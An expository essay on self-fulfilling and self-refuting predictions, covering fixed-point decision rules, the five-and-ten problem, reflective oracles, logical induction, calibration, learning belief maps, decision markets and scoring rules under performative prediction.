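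With the interview formula, the report with the highest expected score is false. Under the quadratic score, one of the paper's standard scoring rules, a forecaster who reports certain success scores 1 if the candidate succeeds and −1 if she fails. If the report influences her as her own credence did, she succeeds with probability 0.8, so the expected score is 0.6. The honest report of 0.5 scores 0.5 whatever happens. Reporting certain failure also has an expected score of 0.6, so the forecaster has no preference for helping her. The paper proves that every scoring rule of this honesty-rewarding kind has the same weakness for some f, even when f has only one fixed point and merely dampens the influence of the report.

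Machine learning has terms for this difference. Companies often train a model on data that its earlier predictions have influenced. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call a model "performatively stable" if no other model better predicts the data that results from using it. They call it "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. They note that these are generally different models. A firm might predict interview results under the formula above, first announcing certain success and then retraining after each round to minimise its squared error. Its next predictions would be 0.8, 0.68 and 0.608, approaching the stable prediction of 0.5. At 0.5 its average squared error would be 0.25, compared with 0.2 if it announced certain success every time.

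None of this affects the recovery proof. With a copying actuator, f(μ) is already a fixed point, meaning f(f(μ)) = f(μ), so an agent that searched all beliefs for the one with the best results would find none better than the best fixed point. Restricting the search to fixed points leads to worse results only where a belief partly shapes an event, as the candidate's confidence does.

### Acts that the agent is certain it will not do

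An agent that adopts the best fixed point is usually certain of one act, so it can't use the resulting belief to calculate what the other acts were worth. The evidential formula uses the probability of a state given an act, which is 0/0 when the act has credence zero.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, treat this as a basic difficulty for evidential decision theory. A deterministic agent with a sufficiently accurate description of itself would give probability zero to every act except the one it will do, so it could not compare that act with the others. Everitt and colleagues, like Meulemans and colleagues, avoid the difficulty by requiring some uncertainty about every act.

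An agent that follows the best-fixed-point rule can use its belief map instead. Even while certain of A, it can look up the value of being certain of B, which is 6, and compare it with 10.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that is certain of one-boxing can value two-boxing in two ways. If it considers being certain of two-boxing instead, its credence changes, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and two-boxing is worth $1,000. If it holds its credence fixed and imagines only the act of taking both boxes, the opaque box is still full and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000. The best-fixed-point rule uses the first value and causal decision theory uses the second. Causal theorists would say that one-boxing isn't ratifiable, meaning that it doesn't look best to an agent that is certain of doing it. Bell and colleagues show that only two-boxing is ratifiable in their version of the problem.

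Looking up the value of an untaken act also means relying on a part of the belief map that the agent's own behaviour never tests. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the danger in *Embedded Agency* with the "five-and-ten" problem. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, so it should take the $10. But if it is certain that it will take the $5, and believes that it would get nothing if it took the $10, it takes the $5. It then gets $5, as expected, and sees nothing to contradict either belief.

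Demski and Garrabrant describe a careful reasoner that comes to believe such a thing by proving it. Their agent knows its own program and the program of its surroundings. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Suppose there were a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The agent would find the proof and take the $5, so the first half of the statement would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent wouldn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true.

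The agent can go through this reasoning too. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", one can prove the statement itself. The statement is therefore provable. An agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5, and every step of its logic is valid. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking longer doesn't help the agent, because it found the proof by searching for a long time.

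The agent's belief map has a wrong entry for certainty of taking the $10. The correct map gives V(q) = 5 + 5q, where q is the credence in taking the $10, and the best fixed point is q = 1. With the wrong entry, certainty of taking the $10 seems to be worth 0 and certainty of taking the $5 seems to be worth 5. The best-fixed-point rule then selects the $5, and the agent takes it, as predicted. The rule avoids the division by zero, but it gives the agent no way to get the untested entries right.

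A natural fix is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, so that all the conditional probabilities exist, but they can still be misleading. Soares and Fallenstein, as well as Demski and Garrabrant, discuss an agent that almost always makes the worse choice, and would make the better one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose that the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, that damage subtracts 100, and that the agent goes right only in the one case in a thousand when a ray has hit it. Going right then implies that the agent is damaged, so the right path has a value of −90 under the evidential formula. The agent therefore goes left unless it is damaged, which preserves the correlation between going right and being damaged.

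The causal formula handles this case correctly. Going right doesn't cause the damage, so the risk is one in a thousand on either path, and the right path is worth 9.9 against 4.9 for the left. A belief map that describes what being certain of going right would cause also gives 9.9. But an agent that filled in its map from the record of times it went right would enter −90.

Some have tried to repair the evidential rule directly. In the post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, the agent consults an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about conditional probabilities, to find out which act gives it the better chance of winning. Another approach forces the agent to try each act occasionally. This gives it evidence about all of them, but raises problems about what an agent can learn from acts it didn't mean to do.

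People seem to manage without any of this. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that she will take the $10. Asked what would happen if she took the $5, she can only think that she would have to be blind. Her answer is absurd but harmless, because the act she is wrong about is the worse one.

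## Predictions that refute themselves: when a fixed point exists

The best-fixed-point rule applies only when the belief map f has a fixed point, and some maps have none. For example, let X be the proposition "my credence in X is below 0.5". Then f(p) is 1 when the credence p is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. No credence in X is close to correct, because f(p) always differs from p by at least 0.5.

A machine can have the same structure. Suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to run when the robot's credence that it will run is below 0.5, and to stay off otherwise. If running is worth 10 and staying off is worth 0, a robot certain that the motor will stay off gets 10 every time. But its belief is false every time, so the best-fixed-point rule excludes that belief. The rule excludes every other belief too, so it recommends nothing.

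Agents that predict each other can have the same problem without any special wiring. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives the example of matching pennies, in which two players each pick heads or tails. The first player wins if the picks match, and the second wins if they differ. If both could predict each other perfectly, whichever player was about to lose would switch, so no pair of definite picks is consistent with the predictions. If each player tries to predict the other by running its program, neither program finishes.

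### Brouwer's theorem

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, published in 1912, implies that a map from probabilities to probabilities can lack a fixed point only if it has a jump, as X's belief map does. If C is a non-empty, compact and convex set in a finite-dimensional space, and f is a continuous function from C to itself, then f(μ) = μ for at least one μ in C.

Here "compact" means the set is bounded and includes its edges. "Convex" means the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. "Continuous" means f has no jumps, so a small enough change in the belief changes the resulting probabilities as little as one likes. The joint probability distributions over finitely many propositions form a compact set, which is also convex because any mixture of two distributions is another distribution. So a continuous belief map over finitely many propositions always has a fixed point.

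With one proposition, a continuous f always has a fixed point. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must be zero at some p from 0 to 1.

The conditions on the set matter as well. If an agent's credences could only be 0 or 1, the set of credences wouldn't be convex. A device that did the opposite of what the agent expected would then leave it with no correct belief, even though the map is continuous, as any map on a set of isolated points is. If the agent could never be certain of anything, the set would lack its endpoints, 0 and 1. The continuous map f(p) = (1 + p)/2 would then have no fixed point in the set, because f(p) is greater than p whenever p is less than 1.

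Real devices often smooth out the jump. Suppose the contrary motor reads the robot's credence through a sensor that is off by up to 0.01 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. For credences within 0.01 of 0.5, the motor then runs with probability

f(p) = 0.5 − 50(p − 0.5).

A credence of 0.495 makes the robot run with probability 0.75, a credence of 0.5 with probability 0.5, and a credence of 0.505 with probability 0.25. The robot now has a correct belief if its credence is 0.5. A better sensor would make the curve steeper, but the fixed point would stay at 0.5. The robot gets 5 on average, and it still has no choice, because this is the only fixed point.

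Demski attributes the smoothness to the agent instead of the device. In *FixDT* the belief map is the agent's view of how the world responds to it, so requiring the map to be continuous can express a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. Such an agent would treat the probability of X as falling very quickly, but not instantly, from 1 to 0 as its credence passes 0.5.

### Filling in the jump

For maps that jump, Mennen replaces f with a map F that can send one belief to a set of probabilities, and then applies Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. A fixed point of F is a belief that belongs to the set F sends it to.

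For X, f equals 1 for credences below 0.5 and 0 for credences of 0.5 and above. The first step is to close the graph of f by adding every point that it approaches without reaching. As the credence rises towards 0.5, the graph approaches the point (0.5, 1). Adding that point gives F both 0 and 1 as values at 0.5.

This doesn't yet give a fixed point, because 0.5 is neither 0 nor 1. The second step is to expand F(0.5) to the whole interval from 0 to 1. On the graph, this adds a vertical line connecting the two halves of the curve. The diagonal crosses that line at height 0.5, so 0.5 belongs to F(0.5) and is a fixed point. It is the only one, because F still sends every lower credence to 1 and every higher credence to 0.

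Kakutani's theorem guarantees that this works in general. If F assigns to each point μ of a non-empty compact convex set a non-empty convex subset of that set, and the graph of F is closed, then some μ belongs to F(μ). We meet these conditions by closing the graph and filling in the values to make them convex.

An agent whose credence in X is exactly 0.5 still makes X false, so the repair doesn't make 0.5 a correct credence. It is only an average of what happens on either side of the jump.

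Filling in a jump can also add a fixed point to a map that already has some. If a motor runs only when the robot's credence that it will run is above 0.75, credences of 0 and 1 are already correct, and filling in the jump makes 0.75 a third fixed point. If running is worth 10 and staying off is worth 0, the new point has an expected value of 7.5, so a robot that wants the best fixed point still picks a credence of 1. The new point could matter to an agent that values suspense.

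### Beliefs that are almost fixed

Mennen makes the repaired fixed point closer to a correct belief by adding a small random error that the agent doesn't know. Suppose the agent aims for a credence of 0.5 in X but ends up anywhere between 0.499 and 0.501, with equal probability. Half the time its credence is below 0.5 and X is true. In a thousand such cases, its credence is about 0.5 each time and X is true about 500 times.

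The error must be distributed so that the probability of X closely matches the agent's credence in it. If X is instead "my credence in X is below 0.8", the repaired fixed point is 0.8, but an error equally likely to fall on either side would make X true only half the time. The agent's credence has to end up just below 0.8 in 80% of cases and just above it in the other 20%. Mennen proposes that the agent compare these almost-fixed beliefs by expected utility, as it would compare exact fixed points.

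This only helps an agent that can't see its own credence exactly. If it knew that its credence was 0.4997, it would know that X was true, and 0.4997 would be a poor credence to have. Mennen justifies the error by assuming that the agent's self-knowledge is slightly imprecise, and cites two theories that build in such a limit. (The post puts the imprecision in the agent's knowledge of its utility function, but both theories are about knowledge of one's own probabilities, which is also what the argument seems to need.)

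The theory with the smaller error concerns logic. In 1936, the logician Alfred Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't contain a predicate for its own true sentences, since it could then express "this sentence is not true". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, announced a partial way around this in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a language can contain a symbol for its own probability function P, provided that P describes itself with an infinitesimal error.

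Their condition is that whenever P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, P gives probability 1 to the statement that it does. Let X be the sentence "P(X) is below 0.5". If P(X) were 0.4, P would have to give probability 1 to "P(X) is between 0.3 and 0.45", which implies X, so P(X) would have to be 1. If P(X) were 0.6, the same argument would make it 0. If P(X) is exactly 0.5, P gives probability 1 to "P(X) is between 0.499 and 0.501" and to every narrower range around 0.5, but each of these ranges includes numbers on both sides of 0.5, so P can give X probability 0.5 without contradiction.

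To show that such a P exists, they assign to each candidate function the set of all functions that describe it correctly in this sense. An extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions then gives a function that belongs to its own set. A probability function gives every sentence a number, including the paradoxical ones. An older approach calls paradoxical sentences neither true nor false, but according to MIRI's excerpt from the draft, this can also leave a great many ordinary sentences about the language undefined.

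### Oracles and markets

Fallenstein and colleagues apply the same idea to programs that predict programs. They imagine an oracle, a device that programs can query about whether some program M will output 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. They call an oracle "reflective" if it meets these conditions even for programs that query the oracle themselves.

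One such program queries the oracle on whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the answer (1 for no, 0 for yes). If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, the program would always output 1, which would also make the answer wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, which is the one case where the oracle may answer at random.

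The freedom to randomise when the probability equals p corresponds to the vertical line in the repair of X. The existence proof again uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. Two players of matching pennies who consult a reflective oracle each pick heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in general such players play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

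*Logical Induction* (2016) needs only Brouwer's theorem, because it rules out jumps. It describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where simple programs trade shares in the sentences, and a share pays $1 if its sentence is true. Each trader's purchases must vary continuously with the prices, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling.

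For each day n, consider a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If traders expected the price to be clearly below 80 cents, they would buy and push it up. If they expected it to be clearly above, they would sell and push it down. *Logical Induction* proves that the price on day n converges to 80 cents as n grows. It compares this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely it is that you will give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. Your credence would end up so close to 80% that you couldn't tell whether the scanner would find it below 80%.

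In the other theory that Mennen cites, the reasoner also learns what its own probabilities are, with an error that shrinks towards zero over time. Some error remains on any given day, so the reasoner can be uncertain about the sentence.

### Forecasting against an opponent

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, describe a place where it rains on a given day if and only if the forecast chance of rain is below 50%. They ask whether a forecaster there can still be calibrated, which means that in the long run it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%, and likewise for every other forecast. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can't be, because it rains on every day with a forecast of 40% and on no day with a forecast of 50%.

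One solution is to randomise. The forecaster announces only multiples of, say, 0.1 and records how often it rains after each forecast. Suppose it has rained on 46% of the days with a forecast of 0.4, 6 points more than forecast, and on 48% of the days with a forecast of 0.5, 2 points less. Under Foster and Hart's procedure, the forecaster then announces 0.4 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 with probability 3/4, so that the past errors cancel on average. They prove that the long-run average error is at most 0.05, half the gap between neighbouring forecasts, whatever the weather.

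But the guarantee holds only if the weather does not depend on the outcome of the draw, though it may depend on the past and on the forecaster's method, including the probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. If the weather could also depend on the number drawn, it could rain after every forecast of 0.4 and stay dry after every forecast of 0.5, and the guarantee would fail.

The other solution keeps the forecast deterministic and relaxes the test. Ordinary calibration treats days with 69.9% forecasts separately from days with 70% forecasts. Foster and Hart's "continuous calibration" pools nearby forecasts, with weights that change gradually, before comparing them with the weather. A forecaster can pass this test by choosing each forecast to be a fixed point, which exists by Brouwer's theorem. This is guaranteed to work even if the weather responds to the announced forecast.

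| | Randomised forecasts | Fixed-point forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Test passed | Ordinary calibration, up to a small error | Continuous calibration |
| Mathematical tool | Minimax theorem for two-player games | Brouwer's theorem |
| Can the event respond to the forecast itself? | No, only to the probabilities of each forecast | Yes |

A belief that affects its own truth belongs in the right-hand column, because the contrary motor responds to the credence the robot actually has. Mennen's noisy credences in X are random, but they would fail ordinary calibration because X is true whenever the credence is 0.4997 and false whenever it is 0.5003. They nearly pass the continuous test, which pools these two credences.

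### Finding a fixed point

Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems guarantee a fixed point without locating it. The obvious way to look for one is to repeatedly replace a belief p with f(p), but this can fail even when f is continuous. If f(p) = 1 − p, a credence that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. With the contrary motor and its imprecise sensor, even a starting credence of 0.499, which is very close to the fixed point, leads to 0.55, then 0, then 1, then 0 again.

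The market in *Logical Induction* has the same problem. Its price is a fixed point of a map that adds the net number of shares traders want to buy to the current price, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose that at a price of v, traders want 4(0.8 − v) shares. At 0.8 they want none, so 0.8 is a fixed point. But if the price starts at 0.7, applying the map repeatedly gives 1, then 0.2, then 1 again, and the price never settles.

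*Logical Induction* therefore finds its prices by brute force. Its algorithm checks possible sets of prices, all of them fractions, one by one until it finds a set at which the day's trades can't earn more than a tiny amount, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Any set close enough to an exact fixed point passes this check, and fractions come arbitrarily close to any number, so the search always ends, though it may take extremely long.

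For a single proposition and a continuous f, the agent can search much more quickly. f(p) − p can't be negative at 0 or positive at 1, so the agent can check its sign at 0.5, keep the half of the interval where the sign must change, and repeat. Ten checks narrow the fixed point down to an interval of about 0.001. But this search finds only one fixed point, and the best-fixed-point rule requires the agent to compare them all.

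Finding a fixed point is harder with many propositions. In 2021, Foster and Hart placed their fixed-point forecasts in the complexity class PPAD, which researchers believed to include problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Their randomised forecasts need only linear programming, for which efficient algorithms exist. Reflective oracles are harder still to compute. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses them to construct "limit-computable" strategies, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, but in general can't tell how close it has come.

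Repeatedly applying f is certain to work if f is a contraction, which means that for some number k below 1,

|f(p) − f(q)| ≤ k|p − q|

for all credences p and q. Each application then shrinks the distance to the fixed point by at least the factor k. The interview formula, 0.2 + 0.6x, is a contraction with k = 0.6, which is why the repeated predictions approached 0.5.

But a contraction has only one fixed point. If p and q were both fixed, then |p − q| = |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ k|p − q|, and since k < 1, p must equal q. So whenever this method is guaranteed to succeed, the agent has no fixed points to choose between. A copying actuator only just fails the condition, because it leaves the distance between two credences unchanged (k = 1). Every credence about the act is then a fixed point.

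Demski accepts this consequence and has the agent search for its fixed points instead of moving towards one step by step. In the placebo example, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A patient who starts with a credence of 0.4 and keeps applying f moves to 0.3 and then to 0.1, where she stays. A patient who examines the whole of f also finds 0.9.

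## How predictions drive acts, and which fixed points can be learned

A patient who examines her whole belief map can find its best fixed point, but she must first have the map. Demski wants a robot to discover for itself that its motor responds to its credences. If engineers had to program this in, they would in effect be giving the robot the list of acts that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary. Whether the robot can discover this link depends a good deal on how its actuator turns credences into acts.

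### Response curves

An actuator's response curve gives the probability that the motor runs for each credence q that it will run. For a copying actuator, this probability is q itself. A threshold actuator runs the motor whenever q is above some level, say 0.75, and otherwise leaves it off. A gentler alternative is the S-shaped curve

s(q) = 3q² − 2q³,

which exaggerates whichever way the robot already leans. Its fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. With a credence of 0.6, the motor runs with probability 0.648. If the robot then adopts 0.648 as its credence, the probability rises to about 0.716, then to 0.803, and so on towards 1. A credence of 0.4 leads towards 0 in the same way. So 0 and 1 are stable, and 1/2 is unstable.

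The slope of the curve shows this without iteration. If a credence is slightly off a fixed point, applying the curve multiplies the gap by roughly the slope at that point, so the fixed point is stable if the slope is between −1 and 1 and unstable if the curve is steeper. The slope of s is 6q(1 − q), which is 1.5 in the middle and 0 at both ends.

An engineer could also build the reverse curve, which departs from the diagonal by the same amount in the opposite direction:

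r(q) = 2q − 3q² + 2q³.

It has the same three fixed points, but its slope is 0.5 at the middle one and 2 at the ends, so only the middle one is stable. Even a credence of 0.99 falls to 0.980 and then falls further.

| Response curve | Fixed points | Stable ones | Next three values from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Every credence | None | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Threshold at 0.75 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
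| S-curve | 0, 1/2 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.648, 0.716, 0.803 |
| Reverse curve | 0, 1/2 and 1 | 1/2 | 0.552, 0.526, 0.513 |

If running is worth 10 and staying off is worth 0, a robot that knows its curve adopts a credence of 1 in all four cases, but one that has to learn its curve may never reach that credence.

### Learning from events

The robot can't learn the belief map just by fitting a curve, because it can't try out a credence and observe the resulting probability. When it holds a credence of 0.8, it observes only whether the motor runs. It also can't hold 0.8 a thousand times to estimate the probability from how often the motor runs, unless 0.8 is a fixed point of the map it currently believes is correct, because the epistemic constraint allows only fixed points of that map.

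Demski imagines an agent that has several hypotheses about the map and gives each a weight. The agent uses the weighted average of the hypotheses as its own map, adopts a fixed point of that average, and afterwards adjusts the weights. For example, if its credence in X was 1/2, a hypothesis that put the resulting probability at 1/3 should gain weight when X turns out false.

This can fail even when one of the hypotheses is exactly right. In Demski's example, the true map has a good fixed point and a bad one, and the only rival hypothesis is a map that moves every belief halfway towards the bad one.

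The example is at its starkest with a copying actuator. The true map is then q, and the bad fixed point is a credence of 0, at which the motor never runs. The false hypothesis maps q to q/2. If it has weight w, the agent's map is

(1 − w)q + w · q/2 = (1 − w/2)q,

which equals q only at q = 0, however small w is. With w = 0.01, the robot is 99% sure of the truth, but it thinks that a credence of 0.8 would make the motor run with probability 0.796. It thinks something similar about every other credence above 0, so the only belief it can hold is that the motor will stay off. The motor stays off. Both hypotheses predicted this with certainty, so w is still 0.01 after a million rounds, and the robot has earned nothing.

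### Why stable fixed points do better

With the S-curve as the true map and the same false hypothesis, the agent's map is (1 − w)(3q² − 2q³) + w · q/2. For w = 0.01 this has fixed points at 0, about 0.505 and about 0.995. The robot adopts 0.995, and the motor runs almost every time. The true hypothesis gave each run a probability close to 1, while the false one gave it just under one half. Each run therefore roughly halves the odds in favour of the false hypothesis, which has almost no weight left after ten runs.

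The good fixed point survives here because the S-curve pushes credences towards 1 more strongly than the false hypothesis pushes them away. The upper two fixed points meet at 0.75 when w = 0.2 and disappear when w is larger, so a robot that starts with more than a fifth of its weight on the false hypothesis is stuck at 0. With the threshold actuator, this limit on w is 0.4. With the reverse curve, any positive w removes the fixed point near 1, and at w = 0.01 the best credence the robot can adopt is 0.495.

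Demski makes the point more generally. If the agent's credence ends up near a stable fixed point of the true map, events come out even nearer to it. A robot with the S-curve and a credence of 0.95 sees its motor run 99.3% of the time, which favours the hypotheses that were pushing the credence up. Near an unstable point the opposite happens: at 0.51, the motor runs with probability 0.515, and the hypotheses that were pulling the credence back to 1/2 lose weight. Demski therefore expects agents to be able to learn the stable fixed points of the true map but not the whole map. (This is a sketch and not a theorem, and Demski presents it as one.)

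This seriously restricts the best-fixed-point rule, because the best fixed point may be unstable and the stable ones may be terrible. Engineers can wire a robot so that the useful credences are stable, for instance with an actuator biased towards good outcomes, but nobody chose the response curves of patients, voters or depositors.

### Finding out what one controls

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning agents, replied to Demski with a model in which learning succeeds. An agent watches two systems, A and B, each either up or down in every round. The agent's credences control one system, and a fair coin determines the other. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it starts with a weight of 1/2 on each possibility.

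Let y = 2q − 1, where q is the credence that a system will be up, so y runs from −1 (certainly down) through 0 (50%) to 1 (certainly up). Kosoy's actuator maps y to ∛y. This is another exaggerating curve, with stable fixed points at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0.

If w is the agent's current weight on controlling A, a credence about A is a fixed point when

y = w · ∛y,

so y is either 0 or plus or minus w^(3/2). An agent that would like both systems to be up chooses the positive value. In the first round w = 0.5, which gives a lean of 0.354, or a credence of 0.677 that A will be up. By symmetry it has the same credence about B.

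If the agent controls A, A comes up with probability 0.854. Suppose A comes up and B comes down. This outcome is about 5.8 times as likely if the agent controls A as it is under the rival hypothesis, so w rises to 0.854. The agent's credence that A will be up next time is then 0.894, and its credence for B drops to 0.528. Over further rounds, the record of A looks more and more like the work of an actuator, while the record of B looks like coin tosses. The agent ends up nearly certain that A will come up and 50% confident that B will, without ever having a list of its acts.

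With the reverse response, which turns y into y³, the condition is y = w · y³, and its only solution when w is below 1 is y = 0. The agent has to treat both systems as coins, they then behave that way, and the agent learns nothing. A copying actuator gives y = wy, with the same result.

Kosoy saw nothing wrong with settling for stable fixed points. Another commenter also thought Demski was worrying too much. The commenter argued that if standing on one's hands under a full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes brought about utopia, nobody would ever find that out either, and people don't usually hold that against theories of choice. Demski agreed that the cases are alike and that this may be how things are.

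The same commenter thought that an agent could search deliberately for unstable points. Suppose an event's probability is above 0.6 when the agent's credence is 0.6, and below 0.4 when its credence is 0.4. If the probability varies continuously with the credence, the two must be equal somewhere in between. Demski objected that exploration within the epistemic constraint can never confirm a fixed point that the agent didn't already believe in. An agent also gains nothing by keeping its credence at an unstable point. In a market, a share bought for 50 cents in an event with a probability of 1/2 earns nothing on average, so a trader who spends money to hold the price there eventually goes broke through bad luck.

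The commenter replied that the agent's own map must contain a fixed point inside any region whose edges it sees as pushing outward. The agent can adopt that point, see how events turn out, and try another if it was wrong. Neither proved their case. The commenter seems right that an agent can infer roughly where an unstable point is, but staying there is harder because small errors in the credence grow.

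### Acts that nobody takes

The false hypothesis in Demski's example keeps its weight because it prevents the one test that would refute it. The same problem arises in decision markets, where experts bet on what would happen under each of several policies and a decision maker then picks the policy with the best forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that only the forecasts for the chosen policy can be checked against what happens, which can give experts a reason to misreport.

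Suppose policy A would be worth 10 and policy B 6, but a wealthy trader prefers B for private reasons. She bets against A until its forecast value falls to 5. The decision maker therefore chooses B. The market then cancels and refunds all bets on A, so the trader changes the decision without losing any money.

One remedy is to choose at random now and then. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed government by decision markets, suggests in *Decision Selection Bias* that such a government should randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise adopt. This tests the forecasts of what happens without the change, and it does much less harm than adopting bad proposals at random. It doesn't show whether the forecasts of what happens with the change are biased.

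*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a remedy that doesn't require randomness. Its agent faces a long series of choices and sees only the reward of the option it takes, a number from 0 to 1. The agent's hypotheses are programs, each of which recommends an option in every round and predicts its reward. The agent must meet two conditions. First, its own estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a program keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing the program by taking options it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the program's recommendations only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the predictions.

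An auction meets both demands. Each program bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every program also gets a small allowance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each program's share grows without limit over time, so even a program with a poor record can eventually afford another test.

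In the five-and-ten problem, this stops the agent from getting stuck on the $5 bill. Suppose the bills are worth 0.5 and 1. Once a program that recommends the $10 and promises 0.9 has saved enough of its allowance, it can outbid any program that recommends the $5 and promises 0.5, and it gains 0.1 each time it wins. A program that treats the $10 as worthless cannot bet against it. It can only recommend the $5, and it loses money if it bids more than 0.5 to keep the agent choosing the $5.

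The theory deliberately doesn't specify what an untaken option would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that can take a sure 0.5 or an offer that pays 1 if the agent's program turns it down and 0 if the program accepts it. An agent that always takes the sure 0.5 could always claim that the offer would have paid 1. Standard theories of learning require an agent to keep this kind of regret small, which is impossible here unless the agent can randomise. Oesterheld and colleagues don't want to impose this requirement, partly because keeping regret small can mean earning less. Their agent learns to take the sure 0.5.

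Their guarantees hold only in the long run, and the agent ignores how each choice affects later ones. Demski thinks this approach may be the best available answer to the problem of untaken acts, but has no proposal for combining it with the best-fixed-point rule. One obstacle is that an agent can test a credence only by holding it, and it is allowed to hold only the fixed points of its current map, whereas it can test an act just by doing it.

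### The news network and the bank runs

Demski gives the practical example of a television network that forecasts bank runs and knows that its forecasts can start or prevent them. The network reports as accurately as it can. When more than one forecast would be accurate, it applies the best-fixed-point rule and broadcasts the one with the fewest runs.

Even so, the number of runs keeps growing. The network's analysts find about 5% more runs than it forecasts, whatever the forecast. A forecast of zero runs would be correct but unstable. If the network predicts 20 runs, there are 21. Its honest reporters then raise the next forecast to 21, and there are about 22. After fourteen rounds, the number has nearly doubled.

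The executives then ask the reporters to cut every forecast by 10%. If 20 runs were forecast and 21 occurred, the next forecast is 18.9 instead of 21, about 19.8 runs follow, and the numbers now shrink by 5.5% per round. Demski objects that the figures are no longer anyone's credences, so there is little reason to treat them as probabilities. Demski also objects that viewers can work out what the network is doing, and if they mentally undo the cut, the number of runs grows by 5% per round again.

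Whether the cut works depends on whether the world responds to the broadcast figure or to the belief that viewers infer lies behind it. Demski thinks this varies from case to case.

### Forecasters who maximise a score

A network might instead pay its forecaster for accuracy. But in the interview example, a scoring rule that normally rewards honesty rewarded a false report, because the report affected the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier version of the work on scoring rules discussed there, explains this with a market. Reporting a probability p is like buying shares in the event at every price up to p. A forecaster who owns such shares profits if the event happens, so she may gain overall by buying a few more at a small loss if that makes the event more likely.

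Suppose the report has a weaker influence than in the interview, with f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, whose only fixed point is 0.6. Let the score be 1 minus the squared difference between the report and the outcome (1 or 0). The honest report of 0.6 scores 0.76 on average. A report of 0.65 raises the probability to 0.6125 and scores 0.76125, the highest average available, because the event becomes slightly easier to predict and this outweighs the small loss of accuracy.

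The proof in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every honesty-rewarding rule has this weakness for some map is short. Pick any fixed point p* strictly between 0 and 1, and consider the maps

f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*.

At α = 0 every report is correct, and under any scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty, some of these reports score better than p*. When α is just above 0, p* is the only fixed point, but the scores have changed only slightly, so one of those reports still scores better. Such cases are not rare. If a smooth map is drawn at random, then under fairly mild conditions the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

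The error depends on how strongly reports influence events. If the slope of f is never steeper than L, the best report under the squared-error score is off by at most L/2. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the limit is about 0.22L. In the example, L is 0.25 and the report is off by 0.0375, within the limit of 0.125. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions* also includes simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear maps, in which the best report was on average 0.10 away from the resulting probabilities and 0.15 from the fixed point.

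For events with two outcomes, some scoring rules can make the error as small as one likes, but they are hard to use. Keeping the error below 0.01 when L is 0.25 requires the rule in the post's proof to penalize a small mistake near 2/3 about 64 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given L.

A map with several fixed points creates a further problem, because the score also favours some of them over others. The same paper has a bank-run example of its own, in which a newspaper's forecast p changes the probability of a run to

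f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1 and 0.9, which are stable, and 0.6, which is unstable. Depositors would want the newspaper to report 0.1. The squared-error score averages 0.91 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so it gives the forecaster no reason to report one over the other. The forecaster gets the highest average score by reporting that a run is certain. A run then happens with probability 0.946, and the average score is also 0.946.

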